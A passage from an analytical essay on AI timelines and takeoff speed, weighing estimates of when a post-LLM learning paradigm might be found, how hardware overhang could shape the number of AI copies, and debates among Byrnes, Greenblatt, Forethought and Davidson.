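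Scott Alexander, in an estimate published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, is more optimistic about the effect of adding researchers. Good ideas may get harder to find as a field matures, but fields also gain researchers, and in his view the two effects usually cancel out, so the time between major advances stays about the same. He thinks the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any other science, so he expects the next advance to come sooner than the historical pattern would suggest. His argument holds only if researchers can divide most of the search among themselves.

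Investors are now putting billions of dollars into alternatives to LLMs. Transformer reports that AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, has raised more than $1 billion without any plan to earn revenue. Ineffable Intelligence raised more than $1 billion in April 2026. World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion, and Odyssey, a smaller company, raised $310 million. Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and has said almost nothing about its methods.

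Not all of this money funds the kind of idea Byrnes has in mind. World Labs and Odyssey build world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Odyssey's head, Oliver Cameron, compares today's versions to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and they will need far more data to improve as much as language models have since. To get it, start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. This is still scaling, with video in place of text, whereas a brain-like method should need relatively little data.

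Ineffable Intelligence is a closer match. Its founder, David Silver, worked on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He wants a system that learns from its own experience without imitating any human data. Byrnes uses AlphaZero as an analogy for how brain-like AGI would learn.

The success of LLMs could prolong the wait by giving the largest AI companies less reason to look for the missing idea. Alexander argues that they won't risk a new paradigm while bigger LLMs keep getting better. If LLMs did hit a limit, he thinks the companies would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, and one of them would work. But the missing idea won't be among those proposals if nobody has thought of it yet. OpenAI has not waited for LLMs to hit a limit, and recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs.

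### Scott Alexander's estimate

Alexander estimates the wait for the next idea from the time since the last one of similar importance, without trying to judge how hard the next one is. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again.

The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. There is then a 25 per cent chance that the present falls in the last quarter of the gap. In that case the years already gone make up at least three-quarters of the total, and what remains is at most a third as long. More generally, if the last advance came $a$ years ago, the chance of an equal one within the next $t$ years is

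$$P(\text{advance within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{a + t}$$

The transformer appeared in 2017, so $a$ was nine when Alexander wrote. Setting $t$ to nine gives $9/18$, or 50 per cent, and setting it to three gives $3/12$, or 25 per cent. An advance as big as the transformer therefore has an even chance of arriving by 2035 and a one in four chance by 2029. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes $a$ 16, so an advance of that size has an even chance of arriving by 2042 and a one in four chance by about 2031.

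That one in four chance is his reason for telling people not to relax. The same arithmetic gives a very long tail, however.

| Last advance of similar size | Years before 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within | 90% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 18 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
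| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years | 531 years |

Alexander uses only the two middle rows, but the others show how much the estimate depends on the starting date. A sceptic who thinks AI took a wrong turn before deep learning could start from 1967 and get a median of 2085. A sceptic could also start from 1956, when the field began, and say that people have been looking for the secret of general intelligence ever since without finding it. That gives a median wait of 70 years and a 25 per cent chance of finding it within 23.

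Another weakness is that the rule applies to any advance of a given size, while the view says AGI awaits a particular one. The next idea as important as the transformer might make video generation cheaper without bringing general intelligence any closer. If that idea has an even chance of being the right one, the probability that such an advance leads to AGI within nine years falls from 50 per cent to slightly more than 25 per cent, since a second advance could also arrive in time.

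The rule also leaves out everything else people know about the field. Alexander's own list of landmarks has successive gaps of 43, seven, five and two years after 1967, which looks like strong evidence that progress is speeding up, so he treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait. But the gaps shrink partly because recent steps look large to people who lived through them. A list written in 2060 may not include chatbots in 2022 or step-by-step reasoning in 2024.

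An estimate of when the idea will be found also leaves out the time needed to develop it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, which companies would not have to repeat.

### The dates that forecasters give

Byrnes defends both ends of his range of about 2030 to 2050. He answers people who find 2030 too early by pointing out that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. Others find 2050 too late, and he replies that a hard idea can take that long. He doubts any timeline under five years because of his impression of how far researchers have got. He added a note to the post in July 2026 but did not change the range.

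Starting from deep learning, Alexander's rule gives a 20 per cent chance of an equal advance by mid-2030, 40 per cent between then and 2050, and 40 per cent after 2050. The history of AI would not by itself justify Byrnes's narrower range, which therefore depends on his judgement of the science.

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis estimated 5 to 15 years, or about 2030 to 2040. He thinks few new insights remain to be found. In his view, they could involve a slight change to the design of LLMs or something completely new, and either a large company or a start-up could find them.

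In an interview quoted by Transformer, Google DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50 per cent, but gave no date for finding them. He said that existing techniques might otherwise reach AGI with some innovation. Needing two ideas instead of one could make the wait much longer if nobody can look for the second until somebody has found the first.

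Nobody has a good record of predicting when discoveries of this kind will come, and one surprise can change the forecasts drastically. In the week of the Riemann proof, the estimated chance on prediction markets that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. (P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) Mowshowitz called the rise an overreaction, though he thought 5 per cent had been too low. Byrnes and Ruthenis both made their forecasts before AI had solved any famous problem, so it is worth asking how AI might affect the search itself.

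### Could language models find the new method?

LLMs might fall short of AGI and still be good enough at research to find the missing idea. The wait could then be short even if every criticism of LLMs is correct.

Byrnes expects LLMs to help find the missing idea, but only in the way that tools like Google and PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks) have helped researchers. He doesn't think they will become independent researchers. He also says he might not care if he were wrong, because the danger he worries about begins once the new method exists, whoever finds it.

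The first answer now looks weaker in mathematics, where Claude has done work that a search engine does not do. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces part of Claude's August work on the zeta function. One copy of Claude had told another to develop a particular idea for limiting where the function's zeros can lie. The second copy found that the idea did not work, then turned the same mathematical object around and got a result in a way its instructions had not suggested. This took three and a half hours, with no human involved and no internet access. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the finished August paper seemed to provide.

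AI might also shorten the steps that people can only take in order. Alpöge's six-week timeline for the Riemann proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. A mathematician and an AI at a rival company then built on it to solve the best-known problem in mathematics. Such a sequence would once have taken years. Hiring more people does little to speed up steps like these, but researchers who think and read much faster finish each one sooner.

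Other evidence favours Byrnes's view. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, thinks current AI could not have produced the proof without Alpöge's guidance. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) likewise says that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. According to heise online, ten leading mathematicians who had earlier tested whether LLMs could produce new mathematics were disappointed by the models' creativity.

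AI tools can shorten the search if they let more people join it. VentureBeat mentions a 16-year-old who has helped settle mathematical conjectures with an AI system she runs from her laptop. If people like her can test new learning algorithms as easily, the number of people searching could grow much faster than the number of trained researchers.

AI may be worse at finding learning algorithms than at finding theorems, though. An AI told to improve a benchmark score will tend to keep the changes that raise it. A new paradigm would probably start with worse scores than an LLM that has had years of refinement, so an automatic search could find the right idea and discard it. A human or an AI would have to understand why the idea might eventually do better, and keep working on it for that reason. TasteVal showed that Claude could choose good experiments over a single research task, but not that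 it could back an unpopular idea for years.

On the other hand, AI agents can take more risks on unlikely ideas than human researchers can. A young researcher may lose a career by spending three years on a strange algorithm that fails, whereas a company that gives the same algorithm to a group of AI agents loses some computing time and can try a thousand others that month. This is a large advantage if small experiments are enough to show promise, which is more likely if Byrnes's low estimate of the hardware needed is right.

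By the end of 2026, LLMs were clearly more than tools in mathematics, but they had not produced a new learning paradigm. Anyone who still expects a long wait must believe both that LLMs will fall short of AGI and that they will fail to find the paradigm that replaces them. The second belief greatly affects the expected dates. Alexander's rule, starting from deep learning, gives a 24 per cent chance of a comparable advance within five years. Including an independent 30 per cent chance that LLMs will make the discovery in that time raises the total to 47 per cent.

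## Why would a later discovery be a more sudden one?

Computers will keep improving while people, or LLMs, look for the missing idea, so the later someone finds it, the more hardware they will have to run it on. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) turned this observation into an argument about takeoff.

They started from a forecast that Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge had each made in some form. Computers as powerful as a brain would be cheap within a few decades, and somebody would then probably write the software for human-level AI within another 20 years, before 2060. Critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to software, and Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, gives them some support. Better hardware has helped programs play chess, process text and interpret images, but better software has often helped more. Between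 1970 and 2010, hardware capacity grew about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science grew twentyfold, but machine intelligence did not improve nearly as much.

If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build human-level AI as soon as some machine can run it. The first one then takes up nearly all of the largest computer that any project can afford, leaving no room for a second copy. It may help design better computers, but the number of copies can grow only as fast as factories supply them. Sandberg expected the intelligence explosion to begin at about the pace of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip roughly every two years.

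If AI lacks an insight rather than hardware, hardware passes the level that the missing program needs and keeps improving for years afterwards. When somebody writes the program, it needs only a small part of one machine. The rest can be used to run more copies or to make one mind faster or larger.

So optimists about software should expect an early takeoff that starts fairly slowly, and pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg thought it was "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity", by which he meant a late but gradual intelligence explosion.

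An early discovery might not be as gentle as this suggests. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the hardware used to train an AI can run copies of it once training ends. Suppose developers put a brain-like AI through 30 years of learning in one year. Their hardware does the work of 30 brains during that year, so it can run 30 copies afterwards. If training takes 23 days instead, the hardware can run about 475. An early discovery could therefore bring dozens or hundreds of copies at once, and a late one would multiply that number.

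### How many copies?

Suppose that hardware doubles every $d$ years, and that somebody finds the idea $D$ years after the largest machine could first run one copy. The largest machine of the later date can then run

$$N = 2^{D/d}\ \text{copies}$$

With a doubling every two years, a wait of 20 years gives $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 copies. AI hardware has recently grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time of the world's AI computing capacity at seven months in January 2026. At that rate, a wait of five years gives about 380 copies. In October Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024, which gives about 100 copies over the same five years.

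| Hardware doubles every | Growth continues for | Idea arrives after | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 20 years | 1,000 |
| 2 years | 10 years, then stops | 20 years | 32 |
| 2 years | 5 years | 5 years | 6 |
| 9 months | 5 years | 5 years | 100 |
| 7 months | 5 years | 5 years | 380 |
| 7 months | 2 years, then stops | 5 years | 11 |

A later discovery lets the discoverers run more copies of the AI only if hardware has kept improving in the meantime. If hardware stops improving after ten years, they can run no more copies after a discovery in year 50 than after one in year 10. If it stops improving as soon as the largest machine can run one copy, they can run only one, however long the discovery takes.

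The overhang could level off without growth stopping completely. When additions multiply by two and a half each year, the last year's additions make up about 60 per cent of everything ever installed. If factories then kept output at that level and each chip lasted five years, the total would roughly triple, after which new chips would only replace old ones.

The seven-month and nine-month figures can't last for decades, because they depend on rising spending as well as better chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. If that doubled every year, it would exceed present world output in about seven years. With flat spending, chips would still get about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Five years of present growth followed by 15 years of flat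 spending would multiply hardware by roughly 5,000.

Investors might stop paying for new data centres if LLMs disappointed them badly, and a longer wait would then add much less hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, they already hold back because the costs are enormous and the returns very uncertain. This problem doesn't arise in Byrnes's scenario, where LLMs fall short but still do enough paid work to keep the data centres growing.

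### What could the copies do?

A thousandfold increase in hardware could be used partly to make each copy of an AI faster and more capable, instead of only to run more copies. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold increase in effective compute, which counts better software as well as more hardware, might give: 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of about 250 for making each copy more capable.

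An AI's speed may matter more than its number of copies, by Shulman and Sandberg's own argument. They attribute the late discovery to serial bottlenecks, and Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people could do in one year what 1,000 people do in ten. If he was right, 1,000 copies of a human-level AI would face the same bottlenecks as soon as they needed another such idea.

In the hypothetical search from the previous section, a thousand researchers needed 11 years, and a thousand copies at human speed would need just as long. At 30 times human speed, they would need between four and five months if their experiments also ran 30 times faster. So for takeoff to be sudden, either the spare hardware must let the copies think and experiment much faster, or few hard ideas must remain.

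### Three things called an overhang

People use "overhang" to mean unused chips, chips in use that the owner of a better system could buy or rent, or the difference in efficiency between an old method and a new one.

There were few idle chips in 2026. The leading AI companies that Albergotti (2026) talked to in the spring for *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* were worried that they had bought too little computing power. Only a few months earlier, people had warned that AI companies were buying too much. AI agents mainly caused the change, because one request can keep an agent working for hours. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that AI companies tightened their usage limits, and that rents for four-year-old chips began to rise sharply when they would normally have fallen. In *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 정 (2026) reported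 that the rent for Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September.

Memory was also in short supply. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI would use most of the world's production of DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027. The shortage was already making laptops and phones more expensive.

The evidence became less clear in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in the preceding weeks. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that in the week to 28 November rents fell only for the B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, and rose for the H100, H200 and B200. On 18 November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still reported that demand exceeded supply. Some sellers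 evidently had servers they couldn't sell, but a few weeks of unsold stock is far less than the decades of surplus hardware in the old argument.

There were plenty of chips that a better system could take over. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, and perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together used less than half. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models or the systems that choose what people see on social media.

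By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 does about as much computing as a brain. If a new kind of AI needed one such chip and did work worth $50 an hour, its owner could pay 15 times the September rent and still break even. If it needed 100 chips, it would cost $328 an hour, and only exceptionally valuable work would cover that. Outbidding other users for chips would therefore be easy if the AI needs as little hardware as Byrnes expects, and much harder if it needs more.

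A recent deal shows how quickly a company can get access to a large number of chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Both belonged to its competitor xAI, whose models were not used enough to fill Colossus 1. A start-up with a new algorithm would not have $15 billion, but it might soon find investors who did. Second Thoughts says it is at least as likely that OpenAI and Anthropic would adopt a newcomer's idea themselves, and they could run it on chips they already had.

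The efficiency gap is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody can measure the speed of a program that hasn't been written. It also doesn't grow over time as the supply of hardware does. Second Thoughts estimates that LLM developers cut the cost of a given level of ability about tenfold each year. If the missing method needs a fixed amount of hardware, its advantage over LLMs shrinks every year that nobody finds it. But the number of chips available to run it keeps growing, and Shulman and Sandberg's argument requires only that growth.

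Some of those chips might be the wrong kind for a new method. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and the links between chips. The size of the overhang for a new method depends on which resource that method runs short of first.

### Overhangs in the past

Chess lets us measure an efficiency gap in hindsight. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a forum post from August 2020, reports the results of 10,000 games between the modern program Stockfish 8 and slowed-down versions of itself and older programs. The results suggest that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994.

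*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* revised this estimate a year later, using measured speeds for old processors. The corrected date was 1997, which means a home computer could have matched Deep Blue with the right program. PC programs did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

But chess programs never made a sudden ten-year leap. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, they have improved fairly regularly since 1951. Stockfish's advantage comes from many small changes, and its developers test each one by playing thousands of fast games, which they could not have done on the computers of 1997. Later hardware helped them find software that would have worked on the earlier machines, as Moravec would have predicted. A large efficiency gap can therefore exist for years without anyone being able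 to close it quickly.

The same experiments show that extra hardware can add little once a program is strong. Halving Stockfish's computing power lowered its rating by only 14 points at the top of the range, compared with 335 at the bottom. Newer methods also don't always run well on older machines. The author tried Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, and found that on an old Pentium it needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach the same strength.

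AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examines several hundred graphs of technological progress to find out what might follow a temporary ban on AI progress. It looks for cases in which something outside a technology, such as a war or a ban, held it up while an important input kept improving. If the technology then caught up rapidly, that would show there had been an overhang. The search found no good example.

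The closest example found in a search for overhangs in other technologies was the land speed record. It did not change from 1939 to 1947 and hardly rose until 1963, although jet engines had improved enormously by then. Once someone put a jet engine in a car, the record rose rapidly for two years but didn't quite reach its old trend. Few people had much reason to build such cars, which may explain the delay. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a forum discussion of the search, also mentions the US navy between the world wars as a possible case, but no other great power's navy followed the same pattern.

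A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are held back by a lack of research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by a lack of compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone works on AI. The objection is fair if the question is what a ban would do. On the late and sudden view, however, AI is held back by a lack of research, so the best comparisons are the cases that the search excluded because the obstacle was in the technology itself.

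The capacity of optical cables, for example, grew through a series of designs. Engineers usually needed one major change to reach the next design, but the fourth required three that had to work together. The fourth design came late, and capacity then grew faster than it did after the other designs arrived, until it was back on its old trend. Progress in particle accelerators has also alternated between slow periods, when a design was nearly exhausted, and fast periods after somebody invented a new one.

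These cases show that a missing design can delay progress and that quick gains can follow. They fall well short of what the view predicts for AI, because the cables only caught up with their earlier trend. AI Impacts also found that sudden jumps in a technology are more likely to follow accelerating progress than a pause.

LLMs had an overhang of their own. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to designs for AI. There was also a huge amount of digital text. Second Thoughts estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. That growth drew on hardware and factories built for other purposes, but it took years. A new method that could run on the same chips would avoid much of that delay because the data centres already exist.

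### One missing idea or many hard steps?

Contrary to Shulman and Sandberg, Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts that takeoff will be slower if AGI comes later. It compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and predicts the slowest takeoff in the 2045 world. By then, AI would have been part of ordinary economic life for years, and people might have a long time to use human-level AI workers before superintelligence arrived.

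The simpler of Forethought's two reasons is that if each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow, it takes longer both to reach AGI and to progress beyond it. Suppose AGI needs ten more steps and superintelligence another four, and that AI makes those last four steps four times as fast. If each step would take one year without that speedup, AGI arrives in ten years and superintelligence one year later. If each would take three years, AGI arrives in 30 years and superintelligence three years after that. By the definition used here, takeoff is sudden in the first case and gradual in the second.

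The other reason concerns how AI can speed up its own progress. It can write better software, design better chips or help produce more of them. Better software can spread to existing computers almost immediately, whereas more chips require factories. Forethought expects AI to take over the fastest of these processes first. If better software alone is enough for an intelligence explosion, the explosion comes early and moves fast. Otherwise, AI has to wait for chip design and production, which makes the explosion later and slower.

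The two correlations follow from different causes of delay. Forethought considers delay caused by many difficult steps, where difficulty before AGI is a sign of difficulty after it. Shulman and Sandberg consider an obstacle that gives little evidence of how hard the later work will be. If one idea takes 30 years to find and the remaining work takes six months, finding the idea in five years would still have left six months of work, except that the discoverers would have had less hardware.

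Late but gradual progress is therefore easier to defend than Sandberg thought. A long series of improvements would be enough to produce it, if each were useful by itself and people put the available hardware to use after each one. Progress could also be late and gradual if hardware stopped growing, or if the missing idea needed years of refinement.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents a model that contains both correlations, although it has no missing idea. It assumes AI improves continuously with more compute and better algorithms. In the model, as Forethought says, easier AGI comes earlier and takeoff is faster. Davidson measures takeoff from the time when AI could readily do 20 per cent of the world's intellectual work, by economic value, to the time when it could do all of it. He puts the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year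 at 25 per cent if training AGI would take $10^{36}$ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, and at about 40 per cent if it would take only $10^{31}$.

When Davidson keeps the difficulty of AGI fixed, the relation reverses. Making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by about three years. In a short takeoff, AI that can do a useful part of the research appears only shortly before AGI, so it has less time to help. A later AGI then comes with a more sudden takeoff, even without surplus hardware.

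Davidson also gives a reason to doubt that a large overhang would persist through a long wait. If nobody has trained AGI by about 2035, he expects the world to have enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI of the day. People could use that power to let weaker systems think for longer or make many attempts at a problem. He thinks this could easily bring AGI forward by five years if AGI is as hard to train as he supposes. The overhang would then shorten the wait, unless LLMs could not find the new idea however much work they did.

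The best way to tell whether a stalled method lacks one idea or faces many hard steps is to add compute to it. If ten times as much compute still produces a small, steady improvement, the remaining problem probably consists of many hard steps, which people can work through slowly. If it barely improves the abilities that matter, such as learning a new subject from one textbook, a missing idea is more likely. The result would have to hold for several different designs, since a single design may stall just because it is a bad one.

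Incomplete versions of new methods are informative too. Alternatives to LLMs that improve a little with each change would fit Forethought's explanation. The other possibility is that they resemble the fourth design of optical cable, whose three parts gave the full benefit only when combined. Researchers could check for this by removing one part at a time from a new system that works. If most removals reduce performance only a little, the system is a collection of improvements. If several removals each leave it barely able to learn, its inventors may have had most of the answer for years while getting very poor results.

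LLMs seem to have advanced in many steps so far, with costs falling year after year and new models adding abilities. That pattern may not hold for a method that nobody has found, which may share few of the same obstacles.

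## Would a new kind of AI start behind the old one or leap past it?

A newly discovered method will have had almost no refinement, while LLMs will have had years of it. Even if the

new method is better in the long run, it might start out worse than LLMs at nearly everything, improve for several years and then overtake them by a small margin. A new kind of AI would then arrive without any sudden change in what AI can do. Byrnes thinks instead that the new method will look almost useless until very shortly before it produces a superintelligence.

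### Why it might start behind

Christiano argues that before an advanced AI arrives, a slightly worse one will already have changed the world. If each version is nearly as valuable as the next, people will put them all to work, and economic growth will pass through 30 per cent a year on its way from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent. This argument does not depend on how the AI works, so it applies to a brain-like learner as much as to an LLM. In his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt complained that Byrnes had not properly answered it.

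It is doubtful that a "slightly worse" version of a technology must be "nearly as valuable". In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky asked where to find the earlier paper that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and led to a currency with a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. DeepMind's first AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding them. Christiano answered that progress is smoother in whatever people are directly trying to improve, which leaves room for exceptions like these. Although he argued for a slow takeoff, he still gave a fast one about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

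Competition with the old method is another reason to expect a gradual change. Promising new technologies often work badly for years while engineers improve them, and customers switch once the new product is slightly better than what they have. The best performance on sale then doesn't jump, even though the underlying technology has completely changed.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects the next paradigm to start "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate". He reasons that new paradigms have proved useful when the old one stopped turning extra compute into results, and that they let scaling continue. The starting point follows from his argument, since companies won't switch to something worse, but he gives much less reason to expect the same rate.

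Greenblatt adds that developers could combine the two approaches. They could attach an unfinished brain-like learner to an LLM, or first train it to imitate people, using perhaps $10^{26}$ FLOP and the best human data. Either would make the learner useful while its own way of learning was still poor. He expects companies to do this because they want early returns. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

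### Why it might leap

Byrnes bases his argument on the difference between imitating people and learning from them. An LLM imitates what people write in a given situation, which gives it a lot of human skill almost at once. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means rather than repeating it in similar situations. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to learn as Alice does, so it would have to build up its understanding before it could outdo an LLM at anything.

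He thinks this climb is most of the difficulty. A learner that can't form new concepts, for example, will never become superintelligent, but it won't do useful intellectual work either. By the time a new kind of AI beats LLMs at something important, its developers must already have solved every problem of that kind. The success of LLMs shortens the distance that remains after that point, because it raises the standard for being impressive. A program that wrote one coherent page would have amazed people in 2015 but would get little attention now.

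Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, the upper end being 15 people working for two years. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the gap to last at most two years in calendar time, and at the low end a single training run might pass both points in the same week. The researchers would not need many new ideas, because the human brain leaves obvious room for improvement. They could make the AI larger and faster, make it more interested in ideas than in gossip, and let copies share what they have learned. The AI might need a day to read up on a subject that its training had left out, which at its speed would be months or years of study.

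None of this requires recursive self-improvement. Byrnes agrees that a sufficiently capable AI could do excellent AI research, but he thinks that ability would come from the same competence that makes it good at everything else. By that point most of the takeoff would be over, and self-improvement would only shorten the rest. He therefore doesn't have to show that each improvement makes the next one easier. But a few human researchers must be able to finish the work at ordinary human speed, so his argument depends on there being very little left to do.

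He also disputes Christiano's assumption that people will use the slightly worse AI. If training is cheap, the developers don't need revenue to buy more chips, and an engineer could spend a month making the current model much better instead of preparing it for customers. The slightly worse AI might then exist for only a few weeks, and only in a laboratory.

### What would hold it back?

Developers can make an AI larger, run it faster or run many copies of it before it reaches human level as well as after. A gradualist can therefore argue that they will do so early, to compensate for flaws in the algorithm, leaving little to add later. Byrnes replies that if these changes are easy to make, something else must be limiting progress, and he asks gradualists to name it. It would have to allow impressive results but prevent superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't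 think of anything that fits.

Greenblatt's answer is efficiency. If an early version needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, as he suggested, developers will spend years making it as efficient as a brain, although it will already beat people at some particular tasks. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, closing the gap takes

$$T = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

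Estimates of $g$ from past progress in AI differ widely. Byrnes discusses several for LLMs in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, and the table also includes the older figure for image recognition.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Years to gain 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Byrnes's estimate for the core algorithm of LLMs since 2018 | 26 |
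| 1.7 times | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 13 |
| 2.8 times | Epoch AI's estimate for training LLMs | 7 |
| 4 times | A 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 5 |
| 32 times | What Byrnes's two-year limit would require | 2 |

If the gap is anything like 1,000-fold, no past rate of progress in AI would close it in two years. Byrnes therefore has to deny that the first impressive version would be so inefficient. He expects about 100,000 neuroscience papers to help researchers as soon as they understand the brain in outline. Greenblatt thinks it possible but unlikely that researchers would work everything out so quickly, at least before AI can do much of the research.

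Greenblatt also cites limited compute supply, but concedes that companies could expand quickly if they already had big data centres for LLMs. They would have them if the idea took decades to arrive, so his case depends mainly on efficiency.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that the bottleneck is instead the number of separate innovations in the brain's design. There are probably many, perhaps 20, because evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful. Researchers who had found half of them might have an AGI that was very expensive or no cleverer than an unskilled worker. Someone else replied that inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but if you copy a modern engine's parts in a different order, it may not run until you add the last one.

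Byrnes accepts that the brain has many parts and says that an AI without the essential ones would not impress anyone. He has a point, because a change that helps an animal may have no commercial use. A machine with the general intelligence of a rat would be a scientific triumph, but it would not take office work from LLMs. It might be valuable in a robot, though, and Byrnes allows that early versions may earn money in robotics, which would give outsiders some warning.

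### Could developers combine the old and the new?

Byrnes is sceptical about mixing in imitation. He imagines a module in Alice's brain that makes her repeat Bob's words whenever she is in the same situation, and thinks it would interfere with her understanding. He also doubts that developers could usefully add parts of the brain to an LLM, because he considers the cortex the essential part and LLM researchers already know about the other parts that might help, such as feedback loops and learning from reward. A hybrid no better than an LLM would not be evidence against his claim about person-years, because he starts the count only when the new method does something LLMs can't.

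Greenblatt replied that developers only need to find some use for human data, even if the brain's own algorithm wouldn't use it that way. Training an LLM on random computer code improves it at quite different tasks, so a model trained by imitation learns more than how to repeat its data.

A simpler way to combine them is to let the new AI use an LLM as people do, which wouldn't require merging two learning algorithms. A brain-like AI with the ability of a slow student could look things up and get code from an LLM, and it might do work worth paying for long before it could do so alone. This would make the early versions more valuable, but it would not slow the later research.

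### What happened in Go

In his analogy with AlphaZero, Byrnes says it takes a lot of research effort to get such a program to the level of a skilled human and very little more to make it strongly superhuman. Greenblatt checked this against the learning curve of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go entirely from games against itself.

After 15 hours of training, one version had a rating of about 2,400, roughly that of the world's 1,000th-best player. After 40 hours its rating was 4,000, somewhat above the best human's. A lead of 1,600 points corresponds to odds of about 10,000 to one in a single game. The program gained those points in 25 hours, while its total compute use rose 2.7-fold.

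To compare this with other skills, Greenblatt converts ratings into standard deviations, which measure how far a player is from the average. About one player in 44 is more than two standard deviations above average, and about one in 30,000 is more than four. If between 100,000 and a million people play seriously, the gain was about 1.9 standard deviations, or more than four per tenfold increase in compute. He lowers this estimate to between two and four because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and because the larger final version seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings.

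He puts a skilled player at two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one at 7.5. If a tenfold increase in compute buys $s$ standard deviations, going from one to the other multiplies compute by

$$10^{5.5/s}$$

The factor is 24 when $s$ is four and about 560 when $s$ is two. Greenblatt gives a slightly narrower range of 30 to 300. He expects slower progress when AI in general matches top humans, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. If that rate held over the whole distance, the factor would be about 38,000.

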